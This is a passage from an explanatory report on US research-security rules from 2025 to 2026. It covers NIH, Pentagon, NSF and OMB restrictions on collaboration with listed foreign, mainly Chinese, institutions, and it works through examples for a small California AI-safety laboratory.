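NIH said in May 2025 that it planned to extend the new structure to domestic subawards. It has not yet done so, but since 1 June 2026 recipients have needed its approval before adding an American subrecipient that was not in the application reviewers approved. NIH's *Prior Approval Requirement for Changes to Domestic Subawards* (2026) explains that the agency has to know about every subaward to check whether recipients report them. If an NIH-funded university invites a Boston nonprofit to join a project in its second year, the nonprofit now cannot be paid until NIH approves the addition.

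Few AI safety organizations are likely to encounter these rules directly. Projects under the general PF5 call must fall within the mission of one of NIH's institutes, and NIH's overall purpose is to improve health. A study of medical chatbots could qualify, but a study of whether language models deceive their developers would be hard to justify as health research. The notices also apply only to NIH awards, so they don't affect the laboratory's NSF project with Toronto.

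The policy matters to other fields because the problem NIH described can arise at any agency that pays foreign partners through an American lead. The $30,000 reporting rule applies to federal awards generally, and these agencies depend on the lead to report the payments. Other agencies could adopt linked awards for the same reason, or decide that dealing directly with foreign recipients is too much work and stop funding them. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed government-wide limits on awards to foreign organizations.

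## 2025 to 2026: bans on working with listed institutions

In September 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP reported finding about 1,400 recent papers that credited Defense Department funding and had co-authors in China. At the time, NSF and the Defense Department judged such ties case by case, NSF through its TRUST pilot and the Defense Department through its 2023 matrix. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, wanted a ban instead, and by July 2026 the Defense Department had adopted one and NSF had announced its own.

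The committee's reports were based on papers published from June 2023 to June 2025, according to *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (Stoff, Sava and Eads, 2026). More than half of the surveyed papers that credited the Defense or Energy Department involved partners affiliated with China's defense research and industrial base. Some of the work was on quantum sensing, hypersonics or directed-energy weapons. The committee concluded that the two departments had failed to make meaningful changes to their policies.

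The count is good evidence that scientists with Pentagon grants often published with military-linked institutions. But an acknowledgment shows only that at least one author had Pentagon support, not that any money went to China or what the Chinese co-author contributed or learned. The timing also weakens the committee's conclusion, because the Defense Department adopted its review policy in mid-2023, around the start of the committee's two-year window, and papers can appear years after the grant that paid for them. Many of the 1,400 papers probably came from grants that predated the policy, so the count doesn't show whether the policy worked. Comparing grants made before and after 2023 would be a better test.

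Stoff and colleagues counted only papers written with laboratories that the Chinese government itself designates as defense laboratories. This helps answer another possible objection, that "military-linked" describes too many Chinese universities to be useful. Their study, which comes from a nonprofit that favors tighter rules, found that 45 such laboratories had published with US institutions, in nearly 1,800 articles from January 2019 through July 2025.

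Only 313 of those articles acknowledged federal funding. The team estimates that the research received at least $943.5 million in federal money, nearly 72% of it from NSF. That figure may overstate the funding for these collaborations, because a large grant may support dozens of papers, only one of which may have a co-author at a defense laboratory. The team also concedes that co-authorship statistics show little about the nature of a partnership. Even so, the case for a ban is strongest for these laboratories, and it is hard to see why a funder would want to support joint work with them.

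### The SAFE Research Act

Moolenaar first tried to get a ban through Congress, and the House added his SAFE Research Act to its version of the defense act for fiscal year 2026. The bill would have denied federal research money to anyone affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity". *House Proposes Banning Federal Funds for Researchers with 'Hostile' Foreign Ties* (Zhang, 2025) reports that researchers would have remained ineligible for five years after ending such an affiliation, unless they ended it within 90 days of the bill's passage. If the bill had passed in mid-December 2025, a scientist who gave up a disqualifying post in February 2026 would have kept her eligibility, but one who waited until June 2026 would have been ineligible until June 2031. Agency heads could have granted waivers case by case.

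The definition of "hostile foreign entity" drew on several agencies' lists. Stoff and colleagues, who support the bill, say it targets specific entities that a foreign adversary controls and that pose a national security risk. Control is a broad test in a country where the state runs most universities. AAU and the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities called the bill's definitions "enormously broad" and argued that American universities would have to end engagements with many foreign institutions to remain eligible for federal money.

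Critics also objected to the term "affiliation", which clearly includes a professor's job but could also include teaching a short course. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said the bill's ban on a "teaching relationship" contradicted exemptions in the CHIPS and Science Act. The Asian American Scholar Forum warned that overly broad rules could lead to arbitrary or biased enforcement, and that scientists of Chinese descent would suffer most.

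The bill would also have required applicants to disclose much more than the common forms do. They would have had to report five years of collaborations with researchers at institutions in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, money or gifts from individuals there, and any travel to those countries, apparently including family visits.

Supporters argued that voluntary caution had failed. Stoff and colleagues write that simple internet searches would have identified many of the defense laboratories in their study, so American institutions had either not checked or had ignored the risk.

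The two university associations agreed that some collaborations should be off limits, but argued that Americans gain more from joint research in areas such as global health than from cutting all ties. They also defended project-by-project review as good for security, because joint work can show American scientists where China is already ahead. They said the existing disclosure rules "are working", and pointed out that agencies were losing many of the staff who enforce research security policy.

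The two sides were partly arguing about different institutions. The best evidence for a ban concerned official defense laboratories, but the most serious objections were about the many ordinary universities that the definitions might cover. The laboratory study's lead author had earlier urged governments to start with institutions that belong to the military, answer to state-owned defense companies, or have an official defense designation. A bill limited to those institutions would have avoided many of the objections.

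More than 750 scholars from at least 210 US institutions signed a letter against the bill, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025). The Senate's version of the defense act had never included the bill, and negotiators left it out of the final draft, released on 7 December 2025. According to McKenzie's *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science* (2025), negotiators also dropped a Senate ban on contracts between Pentagon-funded universities and foreign entities of concern, and a House ban that would have applied to principal investigators for three years.

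Congress extended a narrower rule, Section 215, for one year. It bars the Pentagon from funding a university specifically for fundamental research with an institution on the Section 1286 list, the Pentagon's list of problematic foreign academic institutions. A senior official can waive the ban for an individual grant if that serves national security.

### The Pentagon's thirteen lists

In a memorandum dated 7 January 2026, the Department of War went further on its own authority and barred companies on the Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies from receiving its fundamental research awards. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, announced the change in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. He also promised a shared database of risk reviews, annual spot checks, automated vetting where feasible, and joint assessments of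 cases that congressional committees had highlighted.

Few Chinese military companies were likely to apply for Pentagon research grants, so the ban on funding them probably had little direct effect. On 9 March, the Department of War (2026) made a larger change by updating its decision matrix, which now uses thirteen "Prohibited Entity Lists" instead of the four lists in the 2025 version.

| Who keeps the lists | Lists | What they were for |
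|---|---|---|
| Department of War | Section 1286 list; Section 1260H list | Protecting academic research; identifying Chinese military companies |
| Commerce Department | Entity List; Military End-User List; Denied Persons List | Controlling exports |
| Treasury Department | Specially Designated Nationals list; Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List | Financial sanctions; limits on investment |
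| State Department | Debarred Parties List | Keeping violators out of the arms trade |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Covered List | Communications equipment and services that pose a security risk |
| Department of Homeland Security | Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act list | Blocking imports made with forced labor |
| Congress, in statutes | Section 889 telecommunications companies; Section 5949 semiconductor companies | Keeping certain products out of government purchasing |
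| The president | Annex to Executive Order 14032 | Limits on investment in Chinese companies |

For most university projects, the nine added lists probably matter less than the new consequences of a match. Many of the lists name companies or products, and the 2025 matrix already used the Section 1286 list and the Entity List, where a researcher is most likely to find a Chinese university. The department will not fund a proposal that includes research with a listed entity or one of its employees, and the applicant can't fix the problem through mitigation. The department also prohibits funding from going to a listed entity.

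Other ties still lead to mitigation, but the department has dropped the milder categories in which reviewers only recommended or suggested it. Mitigation is now required if a researcher has held a post at a listed entity within the past five years, even an unpaid or honorary one, or has published in a scientific or engineering journal with someone at a listed entity. Under the early 2024 version, reviewers only suggested mitigation when a researcher had a recent co-author from a listed organization. The department still tells its reviewers not to reject a proposal because of co-authorship.

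Under the new matrix, the department considers researchers' ties from the past five years instead of ten, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*. But the law firm reports that the department has already required universities to take mitigation measures because researchers had co-authors at listed organizations. This is a burden in fields where papers have many authors, some of whom contribute very little.

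The department uses the lists as they stand at the time of its review, so a university added to a list in 2027 can create a problem for a paper from 2025, even if the researcher checked the co-authors when the paper came out. The rule refers to journals, but AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, and the department has not explained in the matrix whether conference papers count.

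#### Who the Pentagon's ban covers

The department's main funding ban applies to grants, contracts and other assistance "to an institution of higher education". A university may not use this money for fundamental research in collaboration with a listed entity, or with equipment from one. On its own, the ban would not apply to a nonprofit laboratory.

However, the matrix separately prohibits collaboration as a factor in reviewing proposals, and that prohibition refers to "covered individuals" at any outside research institution. The department defines such institutions to include independent research institutes and any other entity that does Pentagon-funded research. A fifteen-person nonprofit therefore can't expect approval for a project with a listed university just because it isn't a university itself.

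The nonprofit has a better argument about equipment, because the equipment ban appears only in the sentence about higher education. But if the nonprofit used Pentagon money to buy a machine from a listed company, it might still violate the ban on funding listed entities. Equipment it already owned or had received as a donation would be less of a problem.

The department doesn't define "equipment" in the matrix. The term clearly covers a server made by a listed company, but it is less clear whether it covers a free AI model run on an American server. This matters for AI research because Alibaba, which releases language models that anyone can download, is on the Section 1260H list reproduced in Georgia Tech's *Foreign Influence*. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *DoD, NSF update policies on restricted entities* advises researchers who expect other federal funding to look for alternatives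 to both equipment and software from listed entities. This advice is a precaution, not an official interpretation of the Pentagon's rule.

Extending the ban to employees also prevents a professor at a listed university from joining a project as a private individual, with no agreement between the two institutions. It affects visitors too, because a professor from a listed university who spends a sabbatical year in California usually remains an employee of that university, even if all the work takes place in the United States.

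### Audits of thirty universities

The matrix applies to new proposals. For existing partnerships, the Department of War ordered 30 American universities to review their ties to foreign institutions on the Section 1286 list and to organizations associated with renamed Confucius Institutes. Each university had to audit the collaborations the department had identified, assess whether they exposed sensitive or export-controlled research, and adopt a plan to reduce the risk, which could include ending partnerships. Their reports were due by 31 August 2026.

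The universities had to complete the audits to remain eligible for federal research funding. The department asked about academic and financial ties as well as research, so a university could have to defend a student exchange that had never received Pentagon money.

On 19 October the Pentagon announced that universities had ended more than 80 collaborations with Chinese entities of concern, according to *Moolenaar* (2026), from the Select Committee on the CCP. If the terminations all came from the 30 universities, that is an average of about three each. Moolenaar called the collaborations "dangerous". The audits show that the department can make universities cut ties, but it is unclear how much risk this removed. The total does not show how many of the collaborations involved research with military uses, and how many were exchange agreements or dormant partnerships that a university could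 easily give up. A university with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake might end a harmless partnership rather than argue about it.

### What NSF announced

On 8 July 2026, NSF announced its own planned ban in a letter to the research community, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* (NSF 26-022). The agency concluded that mitigation was no longer sufficient for projects involving organizations on certain US government lists.

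NSF may not fund an organization if the purpose is to conduct research in collaboration with a restricted entity or its employees. NSF applies this ban to any organization, including universities, nonprofits and companies, and the ban also covers contracts. Senior/key personnel also may not collaborate with a restricted entity or its employees on research that their NSF award funds. This second rule would apply even if the collaboration were a small part of the project and not its purpose.

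**Appointments.** Senior/key personnel may not hold an appointment or position with a restricted entity during the award, even if the post is unrelated to the NSF project. An unpaid visiting chair would apparently count, because NSF makes no exception for honorary posts.

**Outside support.** Senior/key personnel also may not receive research support from a restricted entity during the award. A computer scientist who gets free computing from a listed Chinese company for an unrelated project would have to give it up or stay off the NSF award.

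The organization's authorized representative and all senior/key personnel must certify compliance when they submit a proposal. The organization must make sure that its senior/key personnel know and follow the rules, and it must find and deal with prohibited activities before it spends any NSF money.

The rules on collaboration cover only the funded work, while those on appointments and support apply to the researcher regardless of project. A scientist with an NSF award could still write an unrelated, separately funded paper with someone at a listed university, as long as she had no post there and received no research support from it.

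NSF presented the policy as a way to align with the Department of War and reduce paperwork, but its rules differ from the department's in several ways.

| Situation | Department of War matrix | NSF's planned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Joint work on the funded project with a listed entity | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Current post at a listed entity | Mitigation required | Prohibited during the award |
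| Current research support from a listed Chinese organization | Mitigation required | Prohibited during the award |
| Post at a listed entity that ended three years ago | Mitigation required | Not covered |
| Earlier, unrelated paper with a co-author at a listed entity | Mitigation required | Not covered |
| Use of equipment from a listed entity | Prohibited for universities | Not mentioned |

NSF is stricter than the Pentagon about current ties but gives less weight to past ones. A scientist who resigned from a listed university last month could qualify for NSF money immediately, but would need a mitigation plan for a Pentagon grant.

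#### How many lists

Ohio State University and RPI's *General Research Security Requirements* both count twelve lists in Appendix A of NSF's letter. Other numbers in circulation refer to different sets of lists. The Pentagon has thirteen, and a screening tool that Indiana University built to cover both agencies searches fifteen.

NSF's twelve lists include at least one that is not among the Pentagon's thirteen. UCSF's outline of the appendix has a heading for US Customs and Border Protection, which keeps none of the Pentagon's lists. A laboratory that has screened its partners for a Pentagon grant may therefore still need to do more screening for NSF.

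The FCC's list suits a ban on purchases better than a ban on collaboration, because it covers equipment and services. In July 2026 the commission added foreign-made power inverters and advanced robotic devices. NSF presumably means the companies that make the listed products, but that reading would be very broad for a category that covers foreign manufacturers in general.

#### The reaction

Moolenaar called NSF's policy "commendable and commonsense" and urged every federal agency to do the same, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*. He thinks federal money clearly should not support work with organizations that threaten national security or abuse human rights. A list also lets a small laboratory check a name before it spends weeks on a proposal, whereas under case-by-case review it might not learn of a problem until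 after peer review.

Science seems to have overstated the number of institutions affected when it reported that the ban would cover "nearly all Chinese research institutions", in an article excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. According to the same article, the lists name hundreds of leading universities, laboratories and other bodies, while Stoff and colleagues write that China has thousands of research institutions. Tsinghua University, one of the most prominent, is not listed, according to 华侨网's *损人不利己！美国NSF推新规，“几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Science article. But many of the universities that American scientists are most likely to work with are listed, so the ban could still affect a large share of joint research.

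The summary also includes objections from two American academics. Peter Michelson, a Stanford physicist who helped organize the scholars' letter against the SAFE Research Act, thinks the policy would only harm American science. Denis Simon, a longtime observer of Chinese science, worries that Moolenaar will be able to get almost any institution added to the lists. Moolenaar can't add names himself, but in October 2026 he asked the Pentagon to update the Section 1286 list.

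In *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, a commentary in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, 胡 (2026) argues that NSF is stretching lists that never prohibited scientific collaboration, and predicts that scientists will become wary of Chinese partners who are not on any list.

The commentary is broadly right about what the lists were for, apart from the Section 1286 list, which it does not discuss. This is a weak legal objection, because a funder can refuse to pay for legal work, but it is a stronger objection to NSF's reasoning. NSF argues that mitigation is insufficient because the government has already decided that these organizations warrant restrictions. But the government can place an organization on an export list without assessing joint research. The TRUST pilot was meant to provide that assessment for individual projects.

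### What "collaboration" leaves undefined

NSF did not define "collaboration" in the letter. The Pentagon's working definition covers research with a listed entity that is identified in the proposal, so it might not include an unplanned collaboration that begins halfway through a project. NSF could adopt the same approach or a much broader one.

The law firm Steptoe advises NSF recipients to review joint publications, visiting scholars, data sharing and projects with several institutions. It says that because the ban mentions contracts, it could apply to purchases of ordinary research tools from listed companies, though the firm thinks these purchases may not be covered. It is unclear whether NSF will apply the ban to existing awards. Agencies often impose new requirements only on new proposals and some continuations of funding.

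In the meantime, universities have had to guess what the ban covers. RPI tells its researchers to assume it covers co-authoring any paper from NSF-funded research with someone at a restricted entity, or sharing unpublished results with them as part of joint work. UCSF is a little less strict, warning that co-authorship may count when it reflects an ongoing or substantive collaboration. It also tells researchers not to end an existing relationship on their own just because they have found a name on a list.

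These readings can lead to different answers when two scientists finish their experiments separately and then combine the results in one paper. Under RPI's guidance, researchers should treat this as collaboration if NSF paid for the American half. At UCSF, the answer might depend on how much the two had worked together. Neither university's guidance makes clear whether only discussing results at a public conference counts, though that is hard to regard as collaboration in the ordinary sense.

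The term "employee" may cause similar trouble. A professor at a listed university is an employee, but a doctoral student there may not be. NSF refers only to employees, while RPI's version also includes people who hold an appointment at a restricted entity or represent one, which could include some students.

### Whether NSF's ban is in force

As of early December 2026, the ban had not formally taken effect. NSF plans to introduce it during fiscal year 2027 (October 2026 through September 2027), together with its new guide to proposals and awards, which was still unfinished. The ban on contracts will come through a separate purchasing policy, so it could begin on a different date.

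Some universities have been less careful about the date. Georgia Tech describes the policy as "forthcoming" but also as effective on 1 October 2026, the first day of fiscal year 2027. NSF did not set that date for the ban. The University of South Alabama's *Research Security and Export Controls*, which includes news from November, still describes full implementation as scheduled for fiscal year 2027.

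South Alabama also reports that NSF has already begun applying the restrictions in certain reviews of proposals and awards. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln reports this in almost identical words, so the two reports may not be independent. If they are right, an applicant could lose an award over a collaboration that no rule in force prohibits.

Universities have little reason to wait for NSF's final policy. The University of Kentucky's *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* states that NSF is the university's second-largest federal funder, at $37.3 million in fiscal year 2026, and that researchers must comply for that funding to continue. Researchers who end a collaboration now may find in a few months that the final policy would have allowed it, but if they continue, they may have to end it quickly when a proposal is due.

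### The bill of May 2026

Moolenaar also tried again in Congress, introducing H.R. 8901, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), or SIRA Act, on 19 May 2026. The bill, whose Senate companion is S. 4525, would bar anyone working under a federal research award from using the money for a research collaboration with a listed entity or an individual "associated with" one.

The SIRA Act is narrower than the SAFE Research Act because it restricts what federal money can support and does not make a scientist ineligible for five years because of a past affiliation. A scientist could keep a privately funded project with a listed university and still hold a federal grant for something else. But the bill does not define "associated with", which could cover students, retired professors, consultants and others whom NSF's term "employees" would not.

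The bill does define research collaboration, very broadly, to include co-authorship, data sharing, visiting appointments, joint supervision of students, and anything else the funding agency decides to add. It would therefore settle the question NSF left open about papers. The White House science office would issue common guidance for all agencies.

The bill names fourteen lists. Twelve are also among the Pentagon's thirteen, and the other two are the Commerce Department's Unverified List and a list of biotechnology companies of concern. A final clause adds any other list that the president or certain cabinet secretaries have designated to restrict dealings with foreign entities for reasons of security, foreign policy or human rights. The executive branch could therefore extend the ban without another vote in Congress.

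An agency head could waive the ban for a particular project if national security required it, or if the collaboration was essential for a clearly defined scientific, public health or security purpose that could not reasonably be achieved any other way. The agency would have to explain each waiver to Congress within 30 days. In October 2026, Moolenaar was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

### Screening one paper

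Suppose the senior scientist at the fifteen-person California laboratory plans a paper on how language models deceive their users. She is named as senior/key personnel on an NSF award. Her three co-authors work in Toronto, Singapore and Harbin, China. In December 2026, she wants to know whether she can go ahead.

She should first write down the full official name of every institution where each author currently works, including second appointments. Indiana University's *NSF/DoW Collaboration Screening Tool* searches fifteen federal lists at once but warns that they do not consistently include short acronyms, so a search for "HIT" might miss the Harbin Institute of Technology. She should also check the department or laboratory. The Section 1286 list, for example, includes a particular defense laboratory at Shenzhen University. Stoff and colleagues found that most of the defense laboratories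 they studied omit "defense" from their English names.

| Author | Current employer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Senior scientist | California laboratory | No match, but she must also check her own outside posts and support |
| First co-author | University in Toronto | No match |
| Second co-author | University in Singapore | No match. He has a doctorate from Beihang University, which is listed, but he no longer has a post there |
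| Third co-author | Harbin Institute of Technology | Match on the Section 1286 list |

The Singapore co-author's degree from a listed university does not make him its employee, and NSF's planned ban does not depend on where someone studied or on their nationality. If he still had an honorary post at Beihang, NSF might not count him as an employee, but under RPI's guidance he would count as someone appointed at a restricted entity.

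Someone with experience of export controls should also confirm the match for the co-author in Harbin, because Indiana University describes its tool as a preliminary check. If the match is confirmed, the consequences depend mainly on who funds the work.

| Situation | What the rules mean for the paper |
|---|---|
| NSF funds the work, and the ban is not yet in force | No formal prohibition, but she should ask NSF before going ahead |
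| NSF funds the work, and the ban is in force | Probably prohibited, unless NSF defines collaboration narrowly |
| Only private money funds the work | Outside the wording of NSF's ban, as long as she has no post at the listed university and no research support from it |
| A Pentagon proposal includes the joint research | Prohibited |
| Private money funds the work, and she applies for an unrelated Pentagon grant within five years | Mitigation required if the paper appears in a scientific or engineering journal, but not a reason to reject the proposal |
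| Any federal research award funds the work, and Congress has passed the SIRA Act | Prohibited without a waiver |

If she decides to use only a private foundation grant, she has to keep the NSF award out of the project in practice. If she works on the paper during hours charged to NSF, or runs the experiments on computers that NSF paid for, the research is no longer privately funded. She should also be careful with the acknowledgments. Some researchers thank all their funders by habit. If she does so, the paper will look like an NSF-funded collaboration with a listed university, and a search like the committee's would count it as one.

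She can't solve the problem by taking the Harbin professor's name off the paper. If he did a substantial part of the work, he should be an author under normal academic publishing standards. Removing his name would also hide the collaboration without ending it. If the laboratory then certified to NSF that no such collaboration existed, the missing name could look like evidence that the laboratory knew the certification was false.

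If the ban takes effect before the paper is finished, the safest course is to stop the joint work until NSF explains how it will treat existing awards. If the Harbin professor has completed a separate part, he could publish it on his own, and she could cite it like any other paper. Both would lose some time and the research would probably be worse, but citing a published paper is not collaboration under any of the definitions so far.

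She should keep a dated copy of the search results and repeat the search before submitting the paper, because the lists can change while she is writing it. The Pentagon added the Chinese research company WuXi AppTec to the Section 1260H list in June 2026. The company sued, and in August a federal court blocked the Pentagon from enforcing the designation. The Pentagon took the company off the list in November. A laboratory that dropped a co-author at WuXi AppTec in June would have done so over a listing that lasted about five months.

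## 2026: the proposed ban across all federal grants

On 29 May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, proposed barring recipients of any federal award from spending the money on collaborations with a range of foreign countries, or with organizations those countries control. The proposal is broader than the Pentagon and NSF bans on working with listed institutions, which each apply to one funder and largely don't affect Chinese universities that are on no list. In September Congress blocked the proposal until 11 December.

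The ban is a small part of a plan to rewrite the Uniform Guidance, the common rules for federal awards. OMB (2026) also proposed requiring political appointees to review every discretionary award before an agency makes it, and allowing agencies to end an award whenever they find that doing so is in their interest. The changes would apply to awards made after they take effect.

### What the ban would reach

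Proposed Section 200.220 would bar recipients and subrecipients from spending federal money on bilateral or multilateral collaborations, agreements, programs or activities with a covered foreign country or entity. OMB does not define "collaboration" or "activity." A joint experiment is clearly a collaboration, but a workshop or a visit could also count as an "activity."

The ban would cover grant money spent on research, technical assistance, travel or overhead. If the senior scientist at the fifteen-person California laboratory wanted to speak at a workshop run by a state university in Beijing, she probably couldn't charge the flight to her NSF grant, even if she planned to present only published results. The CHIPS and Science Act protects such presentations, but only from agencies' policies on malign talent programs, so it might not help her.

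The word "multilateral" would extend the ban to projects in which the American and Chinese participants have little direct contact. If ten universities agree to test language models together and one of them belongs to the Chinese state, an American participant using federal money would be supporting a multilateral activity with a covered entity. It would have to pay for its part with other money, persuade the group to drop the Chinese university, obtain an exception, or leave.

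### Which countries and organizations

OMB did not publish a list of countries. A country would count if a statute, executive order or other federal law designates it in one of three ways.

| Designation | What it probably includes | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign adversary | The Commerce Department's list has included China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba | Other laws may use different lists |
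| Country of particular concern | Countries that the State Department designates for severe violations of religious freedom, which have included Saudi Arabia and Pakistan | The designation has nothing to do with research |
| Country subject to sanctions or restrictions relating to national security, defense or intelligence | Unclear | Many countries face some restriction of this kind |

The last category could include American allies, according to Cole Donovan of the advocacy group Stand Up for Science, who used to work on international science at the White House and the State Department. He told Zhang that the Biden administration had placed semiconductor export restrictions on 17 European Union countries shortly before it left office. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule he appears to mean, which weakens his example. OMB also seems unlikely to want a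 ban on work with Poland or Portugal, but university lawyers have to go by the wording, and OMB could have avoided the problem by naming the countries.

An organization would count as a covered foreign entity if a covered country owns or controls it, if it acts on that country's behalf, or if it is affiliated with a covered country's military, intelligence or security services. The definition probably includes every public university in China. Tsinghua University, which is not on the lists behind NSF's planned ban, would therefore be off limits under OMB's rule.

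The remaining part of the definition is confusing. It refers to organizations that a federal agency has listed as an "entity of particular concern", including on lists kept under the annual defense acts or the main sanctions law. In existing law, that phrase comes from a 2016 religious freedom act, and the State Department has used it for armed groups such as Boko Haram. OMB presumably also means the Section 1260H and 1286 lists, which come from defense acts but don't use the phrase.

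Neither definition includes nationality. A Chinese citizen who works for a university in Toronto is not a foreign country or a foreign entity, so the laboratory could still work with her. It is less clear how the rule would treat a private research group in Beijing that the state does not control. The group might not be a covered entity, but an agency could still consider a project with it an activity "with" China.

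### The two exceptions

An agency could allow an exception if a federal statute expressly authorizes it, or if the agency head or a designee makes two findings: that the activity poses no national security risk, and that it serves the national interest.

The first finding is hard to make because an official would have to conclude that there is no risk, while most research security decisions involve weighing a small risk against a benefit. OMB wants these exceptions to preserve agencies' discretion while making senior officials accountable for them. But it sets no deadline for a decision and does not explain how a recipient should apply. A laboratory with a proposal due in six weeks might leave the foreign partner out rather than wait for an answer.

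### The shared office

In its explanation of the rule, OMB assures recipients that they may still take part in foreign collaborations using non-federal funds. Overhead complicates this, because most organizations pay for rent, internet and bookkeeping with money from all their funders.

Suppose the California laboratory spends $2 million a year directly on its projects and $300,000 on shared costs, which gives it an overhead rate of 15%. A private foundation pays for one of the projects, a joint study with a Chinese state university, but the people who work on it share an office with the rest of the laboratory.

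| Work | Direct costs | Overhead at 15% | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF project | $400,000 | $60,000 | NSF |
| Joint study with the Chinese university | $200,000 | $30,000 | Private foundation |
| Everything else | $1,400,000 | $210,000 | Other private donors |
| Total | $2,000,000 | $300,000 | |

The ban would apply to indirect costs "allocable to such collaborations". In grant accounting, a cost is allocable to a project to the extent that the project benefits from it. On that reading, the laboratory would comply, because the foundation pays the joint study's entire $30,000 share of the overhead and NSF pays only its own project's share.

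However, the $300,000 is a single pool, and NSF provides a fifth of it. Someone could argue that NSF therefore pays a fifth of the rent on every desk, including the desks used for the joint study. By that reasoning, $6,000 of federal money (20% of $30,000) supports a collaboration with a covered entity. OMB proposes no minimum amount, so even this could count as a violation.

The laboratory would be more exposed if the foundation paid less than its full share of overhead, as many private funders do. If the foundation capped overhead at 5%, it would pay $10,000, and the laboratory would have to find the other $20,000 elsewhere. If the laboratory could not show that the money came from unrestricted donations, an auditor might suspect that NSF's overhead had covered the difference.

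OMB's explanation partly supports both readings. The assurance about non-federal funds would mean little if sharing an office were enough to break the rule. But OMB also wants to stop recipients from getting around the ban through "cost allocation practices", and it doesn't say which practices it means.

It is also unclear how the ban would treat a director who is paid from overhead and spends an hour a week supervising the joint study, or what records would satisfy an auditor. The current Uniform Guidance lets organizations without a negotiated rate charge a flat 15% without documenting their actual overhead. A small nonprofit that does this may be unable to show what NSF's $60,000 paid for.

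If an agency found a violation it could not fix by adding conditions to the award, it could refuse to pay the cost, end the award or begin debarment. OMB would also let agencies cooperate with private lawsuits over a recipient's noncompliance. The cheapest way for the laboratory to protect itself would be to charge the foundation the full $30,000 and keep the records. It could also rent a separate room for the joint study, but the rent might well exceed the $6,000 in dispute.

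### "Domestic first"

Section 200.202(e) would require research and development awards to go to organizations formed under American law. It would apply to foreign partners everywhere, including those in Britain and Canada. An agency could make an exception if a statute expressly authorized it, or if a senior political appointee found a compelling interest for the agency's mission, the administration's priorities and the United States.

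Foreign organizations could still be subrecipients or contractors, so the Toronto university in the laboratory's NSF project could still receive its subaward. But NSF would have to apply a "domestic-first framework". It could include work abroad, or work by a foreign organization, only if it decided that this was justified, consistent with the program's objectives and in the national interest. OMB lists four factors for agencies to consider:

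- whether the project needs the international part to reach its scientific or technical goals
- whether that part gives access to expertise, data, facilities, study populations or other resources that are not reasonably available in the United States
- whether it is likely to strengthen American science, for example through new methods or networks
- whether the foreign site has the staff, facilities and administration to do the work as well as an American recipient would

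Toronto would have a good case if it had a unique dataset that it could not send abroad, but a weaker one if its main attraction was that the two teams already worked well together. The laboratory would have to make the case even though nobody regards Canada as a threat.

OMB would also abolish fixed amount subawards, except where a statute authorizes them. These subawards pay a partner an agreed sum regardless of its actual costs, which suits small foreign partners that do not keep their accounts the way the US government expects. Without them, a partner with a $40,000 task might have to document every expense.

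The section conflicts with NIH's system of linked awards. OMB would allow the foreign subawards that NIH ended in 2025 and generally forbid the direct awards that replaced them. If both policies applied, the Manchester university in the earlier example could not receive a subaward from California, and it could receive a linked award only with a special finding from a political appointee or express authority from Congress. The proposal allows NIH to ask OMB to approve different terms, but OMB does not address the conflict in its explanation of the section.

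### The case for a single rule

OMB mainly argues for consistency, since the Wolf Amendment restricts NASA's grant recipients but not NSF's. If a partnership with a Chinese institution passes useful knowledge to a foreign military, it is hard to see why the funding agency should matter. OMB argues that one standard would reduce risks to national security and program integrity across the government.

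A test of state control also has some advantages over lists. An institution can't escape it by changing its name, and the government doesn't have to identify every defense laboratory for the rule to cover them. Supporters can also point out that OMB would only decline to fund some research, as any funder may, and would not forbid any.

But OMB offers little evidence that the problem exists across all federal grants. In explaining the ban, it cites no harmful collaborations and does not estimate how many projects would have to end. In its impact analysis, OMB predicts "modest administrative costs" for the rule as a whole. That seems optimistic, because the ban could require thousands of organizations to work out who controls their foreign partners and which funder paid for items as small as a desk.

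### How good is the Wolf precedent?

OMB instead argues that Congress has already recognized the risk for some agencies, and cites the Wolf Amendment as the most notable example. Like the amendment, OMB's proposed ban would restrict spending on foreign collaboration and allow exceptions, but it would be much wider in most respects.

| | Wolf Amendment | OMB's proposed ban |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies | NASA and two White House bodies | All agencies that make federal awards |
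| Spending | Agency spending generally, including contracts | Federal awards |
| Foreign partners | China and Chinese-owned companies | Several groups of countries and the organizations they control |
| Multilateral projects | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Exceptions | A later law, or a certification process that involves the FBI | A law, or a decision by the agency head or a designee |
| Duration | Lapses unless Congress renews it | Lasts until OMB or Congress changes it |

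The most important difference is probably that the proposal covers multilateral projects, since supporters have defended the Wolf Amendment partly because it does not. OMB writes that some statutes restrict "bilateral or multilateral activities" with foreign adversaries, but the wording it cites from the Wolf Amendment restricts only bilateral ones, so OMB's main precedent doesn't support this part of its proposal.

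Congress's choices could also suggest that it does not want a wider ban. It has renewed the Wolf Amendment for years without extending it to NSF, NIH or the Department of Energy, and in December 2025 it left the SAFE Research Act out of the annual defense act. Bills fail for many reasons, so this does not prove that Congress opposes a wider ban, but it does make the Wolf Amendment a poor basis for claiming that OMB is only applying existing policy more consistently.

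OMB may also face a legal challenge. OMB relies mainly on two statutes, one that lets it set financial management policies for the government and another that lets it issue guidelines for the consistent and efficient use of grants. These clearly allow OMB to require recipients to keep proper accounts, but it is less clear that they allow it to decide which countries American scientists may work with on federal grants.

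### What American science could lose

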